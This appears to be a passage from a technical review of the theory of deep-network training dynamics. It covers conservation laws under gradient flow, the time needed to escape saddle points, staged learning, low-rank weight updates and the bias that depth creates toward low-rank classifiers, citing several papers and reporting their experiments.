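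Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that under gradient flow, the sum of squares of each hidden unit's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant. These differences are, up to sign, the diagonal entries of the matrix that a linear network conserves. A hidden layer of 100 units therefore keeps 100 of the 5,050 quantities conserved in the linear case.

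The other entries are not always conserved, as a ReLU network with two hidden units and one output shows. Its off-diagonal entry is a_1 a_2 − w_1·w_2, where w_1 and w_2 are the units' incoming weights and a_1 and a_2 are their outgoing weights. An input that activates both units, or neither, leaves this entry unchanged, but an input that activates only one can change it. For example, if w_1·x = 1, w_2·x = −1, both outgoing weights are 1 and the output is 1 below its target, the entry grows at a rate of 2. In a linear network, the same weights and error give a rate of 0.

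The off-diagonal entries force the singular vectors of neighbouring layers to line up, and the end-to-end equation depends on that alignment. The diagonal entries only balance the sizes of the layers. Du and colleagues also showed that the full matrix law holds between any two consecutive layers with no activation between them, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear.

Smooth activations such as tanh lose even the diagonal part. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived an exact formula for the resulting drift. For an activation σ and an input z to a hidden unit, the drift is proportional to

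zσ′(z) − σ(z),

which is zero for ReLU and for linear units. For tanh it is about −(2/3)z³, so its size is 0.0007 at z = 0.1 and 0.34 at z = 1. The law is nearly exact while the weights are tiny and breaks down as the units leave their linear range.

### Leaving the origin

Rawal and DeWeese used this near-conservation to prove how long a deep network with smooth activations waits before its first drop in loss. Their network has one output and any number of layers. The first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size. If Γ is the length of the input-output correlation E[yx], the waiting time is of order

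1/Γ for r = 1, log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2, and ε^{−(r−2)}/Γ for r ≥ 3.

These are the escape times of deep linear networks, with the depth N replaced by the number of small layers. With four small layers, halving ε roughly quadruples the escape time, whatever the network's total depth. In simulations with r from 1 to 6, Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each r at the smallest ε, and the formula then closely matched the escape times at the other values of ε.

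Their teacher is a sum of several nonlinear features, each along its own input direction. During the first escape, the network grows along a single direction, the sum of the features' contributions to E[yx], instead of learning the features one at a time. This agrees with the linear theory, in which a teacher with one output has only one mode. The contributions can cancel. With whitened inputs and three equally strong tanh features at 120 degrees to each other, Γ is zero although the targets are not, so the theorem does not apply.

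A ReLU network can escape the origin without any linear signal. One example is a dataset of eight points evenly spaced on a circle, with targets that alternate between 1 and −1. Here E[yx] = 0, so small weights in a linear network receive no signal, but a three-layer ReLU network escapes. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* compares the possible escape directions by their speed. The fastest direction in which every layer has rank 1 has a speed of 0.414, while a direction whose first layer has rank 2 reaches 0.5. In the experiments, wider networks escaped along the faster direction more often. Deep linear networks, by contrast, leave the origin with every layer close to rank 1.

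The same study proves that later layers are nearly rank 1 in the fastest escape direction. In layer ℓ, the singular values other than the largest contribute at most order 1/√ℓ of the sum of squared singular values. The constant is so large that, even if the escape speed is half its theoretical maximum, the bound is trivial before about layer 450.

The effect appeared much earlier in practice. In a six-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST from small weights, every layer had one dominant singular value after the first drop in loss, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training. No theorem yet covers the later drops in loss in deep ReLU networks.

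### Learning in stages

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, give a more general explanation for learning in stages. They prove two results for networks of any depth. First, for every critical point of a narrow network, any wider network has a critical point that computes the same function. Second, gradient flow preserves certain relations between hidden units. Units with equal weights keep equal weights, ReLU units whose weights are positive multiples of each other stay that way, and any linear dependence between units in a linear layer persists.

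A network with such a relation computes a function that a narrower network could compute. A simple function is then one that needs few units, which corresponds to low rank in a linear network, few kinks in a ReLU network, few kernels in a convolutional network and few heads in an attention network. Zhang, Saxe and Latham trained six kinds of two-layer network, and each paused at a function that needs one unit before it reached one that needs two.

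These facts show that simple paths exist, but not that training follows them. To study training itself, Zhang, Saxe and Latham analysed two-layer networks whose hidden units depend linearly or quadratically on their incoming weights. Their argument for the later stages is heuristic. The linear case gives the familiar order, in which the strongest mode of the input-output correlation grows first.

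In the quadratic case, the initial weights matter more. In a simplified version, dv/dt = v², the unit with the larger initial weight becomes large first. If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0005, the first becomes very large at about t = 1,000, when the second has only reached 0.001.

Simulations confirmed the different predictions of the two mechanisms. Extra width had little effect on a linear network, but extra heads shortened the plateaus of linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax step. When all the relevant singular values were equal, the linear network lost every plateau except the first, while the attention model still learned in stages.

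Staged learning therefore transfers more widely than the rule that the strongest mode is learned first. That rule held in the digit experiment with an added pixel, where SGD first learned whichever feature was stronger. Tanh networks are probably an exception to both. Their weights start nearly rank-1 because tanh is almost linear near zero, but gradient flow does not preserve this structure as the weights grow.

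### Low-rank updates

In deep linear networks with few outputs, gradient descent changes each layer only within a small subspace. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, asked whether this holds for fully connected nonlinear networks. Their theorem covers two-layer networks with a smooth activation and a fixed second layer, trained on whitened inputs with squared error. For K outputs, the initial weights and the first gradient determine a subspace of about 2K dimensions. Each step changes the weights only slightly outside this subspace, as long as the gradient has only K large singular values and their directions have not turned much.

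The theorem bounds single steps, so the evidence for whole training runs comes from experiments. In four-layer networks, almost all of the change in each hidden layer's weights stayed inside the predicted subspace. This remained approximately true with unwhitened inputs and with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, though less so with Adam and Muon. In networks with ReLU activations, the weights moved noticeably more outside this subspace.

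Xu and colleagues then built smaller networks, in which one added matrix compresses the input to a few dimensions and another expands the result back to full width before the last layer. They trained both added matrices along with the other weights. On Fashion MNIST, a 10-class set of clothing images, they replaced 784×784 hidden matrices with 20×20 ones. Test accuracy was nearly identical to the full network's when the two added matrices started in the predicted subspaces, and much worse when they started in random ones.

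This property is weaker than a bias toward low-rank solutions. The first layer in the theorem starts as a multiple of an orthogonal matrix and can keep its full rank while its updates have low rank. The small number of outputs also limits the rank of the updates, whether or not training is biased toward simple functions.

### Depth and rank in classification

Depth can change the classifier that a fully connected linear network reaches when there are several classes, although it did not with one output. A correct classifier only has to give the right class the highest output, so output matrices of very different rank can all fit the data.

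Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth: From Neural Collapse to Softmax Codes*, studied this choice in a model that treats the features of each training example as free weights. The model stands in for a flexible network followed by several linear layers and is equivalent to a deep linear network with orthogonal inputs. They trained it with cross-entropy and no weight decay.

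The natural reference point for nonlinear networks is neural collapse, a pattern common in trained classifiers. In this pattern, the averages of the K classes are equally far apart and the output matrix has rank K − 1. Among outputs of the same total size, this arrangement has the largest margin, the gap between the output for the correct class and the highest output for any other class.

Training favours a large margin for a given amount of squared weight, however, and that amount depends on depth. By the formula from weight decay, it is at least N Σσ^{2/N}, where N counts the features as one of the matrices. For ten classes with one example each, the table gives Σσ^{2/N} for three arrangements with a margin of 1:

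| Class outputs | Rank | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 6 | N = 10 | Margin relative to output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Five opposite pairs | 5 | 10 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.22 |
| Evenly spaced on a circle | 2 | 52 | 17.6 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 0.03 |

Of the three arrangements, neural collapse is best with two matrices, the pairs with three, and the circle with six or more. Garrod and colleagues proved that neural collapse is not the best solution with three or more matrices and at least six classes, or with four or more matrices and at least four classes. It remains a local optimum, so training can still end there. In the limit of infinite depth, the circle is the best arrangement within a restricted family of output matrices.

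The path of training adds to this bias towards low rank because, near zero weights, larger singular values grow relatively faster, as in the singular-value law. Width counteracts this effect. In a very wide network with small random weights, the outputs first move towards neural collapse, so the singular values start out nearly equal.

These proofs concern a linear model. To test the predictions on real images, Garrod and colleagues trained a 20-layer convolutional network followed by fully connected ReLU layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The effective rank of the average class outputs fell as they added ReLU layers and generally rose as they widened them. Depth had a stronger effect on MNIST. Across 45 MNIST models, lower effective rank generally went with worse test performance, but in matrix completion the same bias toward low rank helped recover low-rank teachers.

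### Larger networks

Networks closer to those used in practice show a similar trend, but apparently by a different mechanism. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked the singular values of individual weight matrices in image classifiers, image generators, speech recognisers and language models. Large singular values grew disproportionately and the effective rank fell, as in deep linear networks. But the singular vectors of neighbouring layers aligned only weakly, so the derivation that explains this growth in linear networks does not carry over.

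Weight decay also complicates the comparison, because it lowers rank by itself in linear networks. Yunis found that weight decay made rank fall further. In small networks that showed grokking, meaning they fit their training data long before they performed well on new data, low-rank weights appeared only with enough weight decay. These runs therefore do not show how much of the low rank comes from gradient descent alone.

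### The end point of regression

One part of the minimum-norm argument still holds for nonlinear networks. In a fully connected network with any activation, each gradient step changes the rows of the first-layer weight matrix only by linear combinations of training inputs. If the first layer starts near zero and the upper layers stay bounded, the trained network's output therefore depends very little on input directions orthogonal to all the training inputs.

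The argument fails for nonlinear networks inside the span of the training inputs. A single example at x = 1 completely determines a linear map of one variable, but a ReLU network that fits this example can output any value at x = −1. The minimum-norm theorem does not cover the choice between functions that fit the data.

### Measuring implicit regularisation

Where no theorem exists, researchers could try to estimate the bias from a trained network. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) assume that the trained weights minimise the loss plus an unknown penalty. They fit the penalty's coefficients to the measured loss gradient, since the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel at such a minimum.

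The method recovered a known effect of the input covariance in one-layer regression. Stopping after t steps of size η is equivalent to a squared penalty with strength

λ/[(1 − ηλ)^{−t} − 1]

along an input direction with variance λ. After 20 steps of size 0.1, this is 0.14 for λ = 1 and 0.45 for λ = 0.1, so early stopping penalises low-variance directions more. Rudoler and colleagues had less success with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training. In classifiers trained on MNIST, a single penalty on squared weights explained little of the loss gradient, and retraining with that penalty instead of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance.

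They did not test the effects of depth or rank, and the method is poorly suited to doing so. At a perfect fit the loss gradient is zero, so the estimated penalty is also zero. A second version of the method compares each weight update with the loss gradient, but under gradient flow the two match exactly, even though depth and small initial weights still bias the solution. In a linear network, this bias is visible because the end-to-end matrix W moves differently from the gradient with respect to W, but a nonlinear network has no such matrix.
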